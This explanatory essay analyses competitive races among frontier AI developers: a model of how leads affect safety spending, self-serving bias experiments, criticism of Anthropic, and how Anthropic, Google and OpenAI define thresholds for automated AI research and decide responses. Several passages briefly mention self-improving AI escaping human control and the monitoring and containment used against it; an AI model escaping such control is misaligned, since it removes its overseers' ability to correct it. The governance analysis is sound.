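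| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 67% | 42% |

The formulas for the chance of disaster hold only for small µ. When µ is greater than *e*, the formula for full information has an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ]. The 42% figure includes this term. When µ is greater than *en* − *e* + 1, the risk for teams that know only their own capability is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ]. With no information, the risk is zero once µ reaches *en*.

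The teams are safest when they know nothing, because a leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. Public rankings of AI models could therefore make a race more dangerous. More information isn't always worse, since at low enmity full information can be safer than private information. New entrants also increase the danger. With full information and *e* and µ both at 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

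In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the same pressure from the inside. He writes that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He adds that Anthropic has avoided the worst incidents partly through luck.

The model leaves out the danger that matters most here, which is a lead that does harm in itself. Suppose a lead of Δ also brings a chance of Δ/2 of some other disaster, such as a war started by a frightened rival state, and that the companies ignore this when they choose their precautions. With *e* at 0.5, the risks are:

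| Lead (Δ) | Disaster from skimping on safety | Disaster from the lead itself | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The figure Δ/2 is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Once the lead is long enough to allow complete safety, extending it only adds danger. A company that is right to want a lead of 0.5 could therefore still be wrong to want one of 0.8.

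The leader in the model also uses its whole lead for safety, since it gains nothing by winning more easily. A real company can use its lead to earn more revenue and pull further ahead. If a company with a lead of 0.4 took only half the precautions its lead allowed, the chance of disaster would be 60%, the same as if it had a lead of 0.2 and used all of it for safety. The evidence for whether leading developers have used their leads for safety is their record of pauses and delays.

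Finally, every team in the model knows exactly how safe its own AI is. A real developer has to estimate this and may be wrong.

### Running both races at once

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. This might be worthwhile if the standards at the "top" were high enough. Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate, so in his view the race gets faster and the precautions still will not work. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can race to the top from second place.

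Amodei replies that it can, but with much less force. He also argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The examples he gives Calvin include strict safeguards against biological weapons, the dispute with the Department of War and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were sacrifices, though he suspects that circumstances forced several of them.

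The disagreement is about how much more influence a company has in first place than in a close second. The spread of safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024 is one of the clearest successes for the Race to the Top, and it began when most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model. Recruits who choose a company for its responsible practices don't need it to have the highest benchmark score either. This evidence gives little support for the idea that a company has to be first, though one far behind might well be ignored. Calvin says Anthropic went further after the White House Accord in September by commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and his footnote in November contradicts that comment.

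### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

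More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for the fastest possible AI development. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's more specific charges that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

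Anthropic rejects this account. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to show that it can both build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remains true to its vision. On lobbying, Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the one that passed. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

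The list of names proves little about Anthropic's safety, since few of the signatories have studied its models and some want faster AI development or represent competing interests. The statement is also about whether Anthropic is safe by an absolute standard. The mission argument depends instead on whether Anthropic is safer than the rivals that would replace it, which could be true even if it is unsafe.

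Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because the leader is the most likely to reach a dangerous level of ability first. Hendrycks's accusation that the company is deceiving itself is harder to answer, because showing that the company is sincere would not refute it.

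### Experiments on sincere but biased judgement

Psychologists and economists have tested how well people judge a question when they prefer one of the answers. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein summarised a series of these experiments in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1997. The participants, mostly students, read the evidence from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers put them in pairs and randomly assigned one person to represent the motorcyclist and the other to represent the driver. Each pair then tried to agree on a settlement for real money, with costs that rose the longer they negotiated.

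Before bargaining, each participant privately predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair to both sides. Participants earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the judge's actual award. Even with this incentive, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award about $14,500 higher on average than those on the driver's side, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher.

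In a later experiment, some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. When they learned it first, their predictions differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% when they learned it afterwards. The bias seems to arise largely while people interpret the evidence. This is a problem for a frontier developer, because its staff know which side they are on throughout.

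In a 2010 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a situation closer to a self-classification. Participants read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, while others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave a public valuation and a private estimate, and were rewarded if the private estimate came close to the value set by impartial experts.

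The auditors' private estimates of the company's value also favoured their clients. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that the sellers' auditors put the value about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did, even when they were paid for accuracy. The participants apparently believed their biased valuations and were not merely saying what their clients wanted to hear.

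### How far the results apply to executives

Students playing auditors for an hour are in a very different position from executives judging a catastrophe, but the bias also appears among professionals. In a test described in the 2002 article, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. They were on average 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts if asked to imagine that it had hired them. A later field experiment in India showed that changing who pays auditors changes what they report.

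Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang found a similar pattern in pay negotiations in Pennsylvania. They asked teachers' unions and school boards which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Teachers in the districts the unions named earned about $700 a year more than teachers in the districts the boards named. Where the salaries in the two lists differed by $1,000 or more, strikes were about 49% more likely than where they agreed. The bias seems to have persisted even though the negotiators were experienced and the disputes were expensive.

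There may be less bias at a frontier developer because its executives would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, which is a stronger incentive to be accurate than a small bonus. They also employ people to look for danger, some of whom openly disagree with them.

Other differences suggest that the bias could be stronger at Anthropic. The students had been on one side for minutes, while Anthropic's founders have been on theirs for more than five years. Self-serving judgement also needs ambiguous evidence, and METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The students soon learned what the judge had awarded, but a developer that underestimates a 1% risk will most likely see nothing go wrong, and may take that as proof that it was right.

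The experiments can't show how large the bias would be. A 30% difference between two valuations of a company doesn't establish whether an executive would underestimate a small chance of catastrophe by a third or by a factor of ten. The experiments also don't show that a particular executive is wrong, since they compare group averages.

The direction of the bias is also not obvious. A company known for its warnings may be quick to see danger in AI generally. In 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through human misuse, at 10% to 25%. The more likely mistake is to think that the danger is smaller in one's own hands. A 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues found that trainee doctors made this kind of exception for themselves. In the survey, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing,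 but only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

### Whether awareness or disclosure helps

Knowing about the bias does not seem to remove it. Before bargaining, participants in one version of the lawsuit experiment read a description of self-serving bias and took a short test to show they had understood it. Their predictions remained as far apart as before, and they were no more likely to settle. They seem to have expected the bias in their opponent but not in themselves.

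A more demanding exercise, in which participants listed the weaknesses in their own case, did help. It cut the difference between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from about 35% to 4%. A developer could similarly have staff write the best case that its lead has become dangerous before anyone argues the opposite. This would take little effort, but nobody has tested it on this kind of judgement, and the same people would still decide which case was stronger.

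Companies more often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it, as Anthropic did to investors in its prospectus. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effects of disclosure in a 2005 study in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this.

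Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict and $24 when they did, so disclosure made the advice about $4 worse. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but too little, and their own guesses rose by a little over $1. With disclosure, the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more.

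The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt that disclosing their conflict entitled them to push harder, although psychologists have had mixed success in reproducing this kind of effect. Unlike the anonymous advisers, a listed company will have to face the same investors and regulators again, so it would be rash to conclude that Anthropic exaggerates more because it is open about its interests. The guessers' mistake is easier to imagine outside the experiment, because someone who has read about a company's conflict of interest knows that its judgement may be off but can't tell by how much.

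Disclosure can work better when people are able to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Psychological Science* in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Anthropic cannot avoid the conflict while it remains a frontier developer, because it has to judge its own lead.

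## Who decides under the developers' own safety policies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each let their own staff judge whether AI has automated the company's research, and their own executives decide how to respond. But the companies define automated research differently and have promised different responses. The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

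| Developer | Highest threshold for automated research | Promised response | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A list of security, monitoring and reporting measures, with a delay only in certain situations involving rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
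| Google | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Strong protection against theft, and a review before release or high-risk internal use | "The appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule |

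### What each developer measures

Anthropic can cross its threshold in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five of what it pays people. METR (2026) cites a survey suggesting that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was still some way from this. Only four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace even an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

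The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one, so ninefold yearly growth in effective compute would have to become 81-fold. Eighteenfold growth would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3.

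Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. METR cites a self-reported estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about four times as productive, but urges caution about the figure. In Cotra's simple model, four times the research labour would make algorithms improve twice as fast. If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power grew no faster than before, overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast. A company could therefore report large productivity gains and still be below the threshold.

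Outsiders usually have to infer even the productivity figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had probably more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That estimate is useful, but it takes two more steps to get from it to what Anthropic has to determine under its policy.

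The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on predicted progress, before the acceleration has lasted long enough to measure. The company could therefore announce in November that it had met the threshold even though, by its own assessment, its newest released model had not.

Google's safety policy sets two levels for how much AI contributes to AI development. Google reaches the lower level when the use of its AI has made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past, but it gives no figure for "substantially". The higher level requires AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities.

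Google may use information about its own research progress, as well as tests of its models, to judge whether it has reached either level. When it tests whether a model could help criminals, it has to allow for people who try harder than its testers to bring out dangerous abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into automating AI research, so its own experience should be a good guide. This argument is sensible, and a real speed-up is better evidence than a benchmark. However, only Google can see how fast its research is moving, whereas anyone with access to a public model can rerun a benchmark.

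OpenAI also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or a lasting fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's example is a model that produces, in four weeks, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models.

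OpenAI tests its models on set tasks, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports five evaluations of self-improvement. In one, the model had to solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of a wider increase in research ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05%), which OpenAI reports is below its indicative threshold for High. The model also beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it could design and run training at the frontier.

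These tests measure what a model can do by itself, while OpenAI's High threshold is about how much the model helps the people who use it. A model that fixes three-quarters of the bugs in a day's work might change a researcher's productivity a great deal or only slightly, depending on what else slows the work down. OpenAI allows for this by treating test results as one part of a "holistic judgment", which makes its findings more sensible but harder for anyone else to check.

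### The criticism of OpenAI's fivefold threshold

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay, argues that the Critical threshold would take effect far too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress at five times the old pace before it had to stop. The essay puts the total at about three years, and notes that this generously assumes the speed-up would stay at fivefold after reaching that level. It dismisses the other sign, a superhuman research scientist, because by then it would be too late to act.

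The essay also argues that nobody could tell when OpenAI had reached the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models, explain how to compare one improvement with another, or give a number for "several". Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for how long pretraining algorithms take to double in efficiency runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so an apparent threefold speed-up could lie within that range.

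The essay contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI has promised to halt at its threshold and Anthropic hasn't. A company can reasonably set a higher threshold for stopping than for publishing a report and tightening security. OpenAI's High level also gives an earlier warning, although the only response OpenAI specifies at that level for self-improvement is better security.

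The proposed replacement uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Development would halt when this reached two months, which is roughly the essay's estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide. The essay describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary. METR's researchers have found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which would be a problem for this threshold too. But a disagreement about a published number is easier to settle than one about the meaning of "generational".

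### How Anthropic redefined its threshold in 2026

Anthropic revised its test for a dramatic acceleration twice within a few months. In version 3.1, from 2 April, the test compared the rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic called that version's revisions mostly clarifications, but acknowledged some substantive changes to bring the threshold closer to what it had intended.

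Version 3.4 adds a requirement that progress be twice as fast as the fastest Anthropic had observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly to the research. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this must seem likely.

Suppose capabilities would now improve by 10 points a year without AI, because the easy ideas have run out. In the best earlier period they improved by 15 points a year, and with AI's help they now improve by 22. The company would meet the April version of the rate requirement, since 22 is more than twice 10, but not the July version, which requires 30, twice the earlier best.

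In response to questions, Anthropic says it would not have crossed the threshold if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were much faster than it would have been without AI. In that situation, AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes, and progress may well continue at the same pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

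This is a good reason if the danger is a runaway process, but a weaker one if the danger is a destabilizing lead. If AI let one company keep up its old pace while rivals with weaker models slowed down, the leader would pull further ahead without its own progress accelerating.

The timing of the change also invites suspicion, because Anthropic made it when, by METR's later estimate, the company's own research was speeding up. Any case that passes the July test would also have passed the April one, so the change can only have made the threshold harder to reach. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would have to announce it if Anthropic crossed the threshold, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public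 mission.

There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid an announcement. It published both versions and its reason for the change, and in November, about four months later, it announced that it had met the stricter one. The change may still have delayed that finding. Public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic would have met the April version during the summer.

### Choosing the baseline

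The July version also requires someone to decide which earlier period counts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

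Hardly anyone thinks AI was doing much of the research in 2024. If the baseline is the faster period after April 2024, doubling it means progress at about 3.8 times the earlier pace. If the baseline is the slower period before then, the speed-up from reasoning models alone would nearly count as a doubling. Anthropic's text refers to the fastest extended progress the company has "observed", which suggests the faster baseline. But it doesn't specify whether Anthropic should measure progress in its own models or across the whole industry.

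The choice matters because the two have different histories. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, and that people are wrongly attributing its effects to automated research.

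Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capabilities in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR had rejected the idea that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, explained everything. The redrawn graph combines a jump with a lasting increase in pace to 1.63 times the earlier rate, and it also fits the data quite well. That would be a large acceleration, but less than the doubling that Anthropic's policy requires.

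Both critics worked from a few points on a public graph, while METR's evaluators saw internal evidence that they could not publish. Neither critic has shown that METR was wrong. Their explanations also might not rule out a finding that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because it need only be *plausible* that automation accounts for much of the speed-up. That finding depends far more on whether the true figure is 1.6 or 2, which the data can't yet settle.

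### The people who make the finding

At Anthropic, staff specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after these two have approved it.

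An exception applies when marginal risk, the danger a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then approve the report too. Anthropic must also explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

An extra check makes sense here, because a company under competitive pressure will readily believe that its rivals would do the same anyway. But the check applies only if someone decides that this argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. If a risk report finds the risk low in absolute terms, the company doesn't need the argument, and the two executives can go ahead on their own authority. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk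 from automated research as low for its mid-July models, and METR agreed.

Anthropic also decides when some of its deadlines begin. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. The determination could come well after its researchers start using the model.

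Employees provide another check. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 of them, and staff can report violations anonymously. Until July, all employees with regular clearance received the full report. They now receive a version with a few redactions because, Anthropic says, the company is growing and some of the evidence is extremely sensitive. As a result, fewer people can notice if the conclusions don't follow from the evidence.

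OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse a decision. Anthropic's board could presumably overrule its chief executive too, but Anthropic's policy gives the board a formal vote on a Risk Report only when marginal risk is important.

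Google requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before it releases a dangerous model, but doesn't identify this body. Outsiders can't tell whether researchers, lawyers or the executives responsible for revenue make the decision. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from that level and that the risk is acceptable, it may revise the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but the revision depends on the same judgement that the alert was supposed to prompt.

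Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

### What a positive finding requires

OpenAI has made the strongest promise. If a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides how long the halt lasts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what its response to a Critical model would involve.

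OpenAI has already had to apply an identically worded promise in cybersecurity. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote that the evidence had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored the model's work and paused any computing jobs that did not meet the new requirements. On 3 September, after its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level.

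The episode shows that OpenAI will admit to crossing its highest threshold when the evidence supports that finding, and that the admission has practical effects. It also shows that a Critical finding needn't keep a model off the market for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about the release, and self-improvement isn't among them.

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026 and now makes no general promise to stop. If it is found to have crossed the automated research threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports on the progress of this work. The policy requires an outside review if the public version of a report leaves out a lot. Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, including protection against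 theft by the best-resourced attackers, but writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

Google recommends that developers protect a fully automated researcher at the fourth level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND, and says the whole field must adopt this protection. Google also requires safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can do, before it releases the model or uses it internally in a high-risk way. But it states that it doesn't need these safeguards for "further development".

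Google could therefore continue to improve a model that had crossed the threshold while still working out how to use it safely, as long as it considered the security adequate. This exemption makes sense for the misuse of a biology model, since criminals can't use a model that Google hasn't released. But the dangers of automated research start inside the company. Google's safeguards cover the main danger if it treats the use of a model for its own AI research as high-risk. Otherwise, they may begin only once the lead has grown.

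### "Anthropic in the lead"

Anthropic's clearest promise to delay is in an appendix, among several commitments that apply only if competitors are in a stated position. The one headed "Anthropic in the lead" takes effect if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

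"Highly capable" means that Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the automated research threshold, so if it concludes that a model has not yet done so, this commitment doesn't take effect either. The clause also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company can't avoid it merely by leaving a training run unfinished.

Because the promise requires "clear evidence", it doesn't bind Anthropic when the company doesn't know how close its rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. A more cautious clause would assume that Anthropic was ahead until it had clear evidence that a rival was close.

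The evidence must also cover every competitor. Suppose Anthropic has two serious rivals and takes "clear" to mean 90% confidence. If the rivals' chances are independent, Anthropic must think each has no more than about a 5% chance of developing such a model soon. If it gives each a 20% chance, it can be only 64% confident that neither will, so it would have no obligation to wait even though it probably has a wide lead.

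Anthropic's policy does not define "soon." A six-month lead is short in most industries, but it could amount to years of progress if AI has made the leading company's research several times faster. If Anthropic counts six months as soon, the clause would not apply to many of the leads that could do harm.

The commitment ends more easily than it begins. Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is ahead before it must delay, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant, even without clear evidence that a rival has caught up. The end of a costly delay therefore depends on a private belief about ambiguous evidence, the kind of judgement that self-interest distorted in the psychological experiments.

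The clause requires Anthropic to delay only while its lead is significant, and delaying also shrinks that lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead and sets the threshold for a significant lead at two months, its rivals will reduce the lead to that threshold after three months of waiting. Anthropic may then resume even if its safety work needs another year. This limit follows from Anthropic's view that the world is no safer if a careful company stops and careless ones overtake it.

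Anthropic would have trouble exploiting the clause freely now that it has public shareholders. It can't easily tell investors that it has a commanding lead while telling the public that its rivals are about to catch up. But it could avoid the contradiction by saying little about its lead to either group.

A separate commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary until it does. That leaves out the case where rivals are close behind and at least one can't show that it is careful, which looks like the most likely case at the end of 2026. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

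### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's policy has a different clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

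The essay on OpenAI's red line calls this clause an escape hatch. Its conditions make it narrower than that term suggests, and the public acknowledgement would make it hard to use quietly. OpenAI also couldn't invoke it merely because it expected to fall behind, since a less careful rival would have to exist. But OpenAI itself judges whether the most important condition is met, that overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

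The clause suits some dangers better than others. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, stricter safeguards at OpenAI may prevent few attacks. With automated research, however, a second company with an unsupervised, self-improving AI adds a second chance of losing control and pressures the first company to go faster. OpenAI would therefore find its own condition much harder to meet with self-improvement than with biology. The policy doesn't make this distinction or state whether OpenAI could lower the standard that ends a halt.

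Google also compares itself with other developers when it decides how well to protect a model from theft. It may accept security below the recommended level if this at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that rule, they could all have equally weak security and consider it adequate.

### A test case from OpenAI's own data

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that show how much room for judgement these thresholds leave. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of its errors is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between.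 For both measures, lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI reported the loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held back for testing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and began to fall by about 14%. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown instead.

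OpenAI may not have crossed its Critical threshold, even though seven is more than five and February to November should count as "several months". The threshold refers to generational improvements in OpenAI's models, and loss may be a poor measure of these. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

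This is a problem for OpenAI's definition, which gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation. Measured by loss alone, that step may have brought almost no improvement, and a fifth of the time needed to achieve it would then be a meaningless threshold. The rapid fall in loss is real, but there is no agreed way to convert it into OpenAI's generations.

Broader measures of capability show no sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a 5 December note in which METR tries to explain why the loss figures depart from their trend when two capability indexes don't. METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output, but it calls this a hypothesis and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports. If the indexes are the better measure, OpenAI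 is far from a fivefold speed-up.

The cause of the improvement also matters, since OpenAI's threshold requires that a model cause it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation in which AI plays no special part. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated ideas and used computing power it could not exploit before.

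An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose research steadily produces enough ideas to lower the loss by one unit a year. OpenAI applies the ideas as they come for two years, then applies none for the next two, so the loss falls by an average of half a unit a year over the four years. If OpenAI then applies the backlog and all its new ideas over the next nine months, the loss falls by 2.75 units. That is about 3.7 units a year, or about seven times the earlier rate, although research never sped up. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certainly right, but the example shows that the data can be explained without automated research.

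The same figures would easily meet Anthropic's test of speed, since seven is far more than two, and Anthropic's standard requires only that automated research be a plausible cause. But Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", and OpenAI would not meet it on the capability indexes. Neither policy specifies a measure, so the answer under either one depends mainly on which measure the company chooses. A positive finding would oblige OpenAI to halt, but would oblige Anthropic mostly to report and take precautions.

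Only OpenAI can make the finding for OpenAI. In September, about seven months after the loss began to fall faster, the company was relying on tests such as the debugging exercise, which placed GPT-6 Astra below its threshold for High. METR could do its calculation only because OpenAI chose to publish the data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for publishing it despite the real disadvantage to itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

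Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Common limits would still make companies easier to compare, although each would report its own figures.

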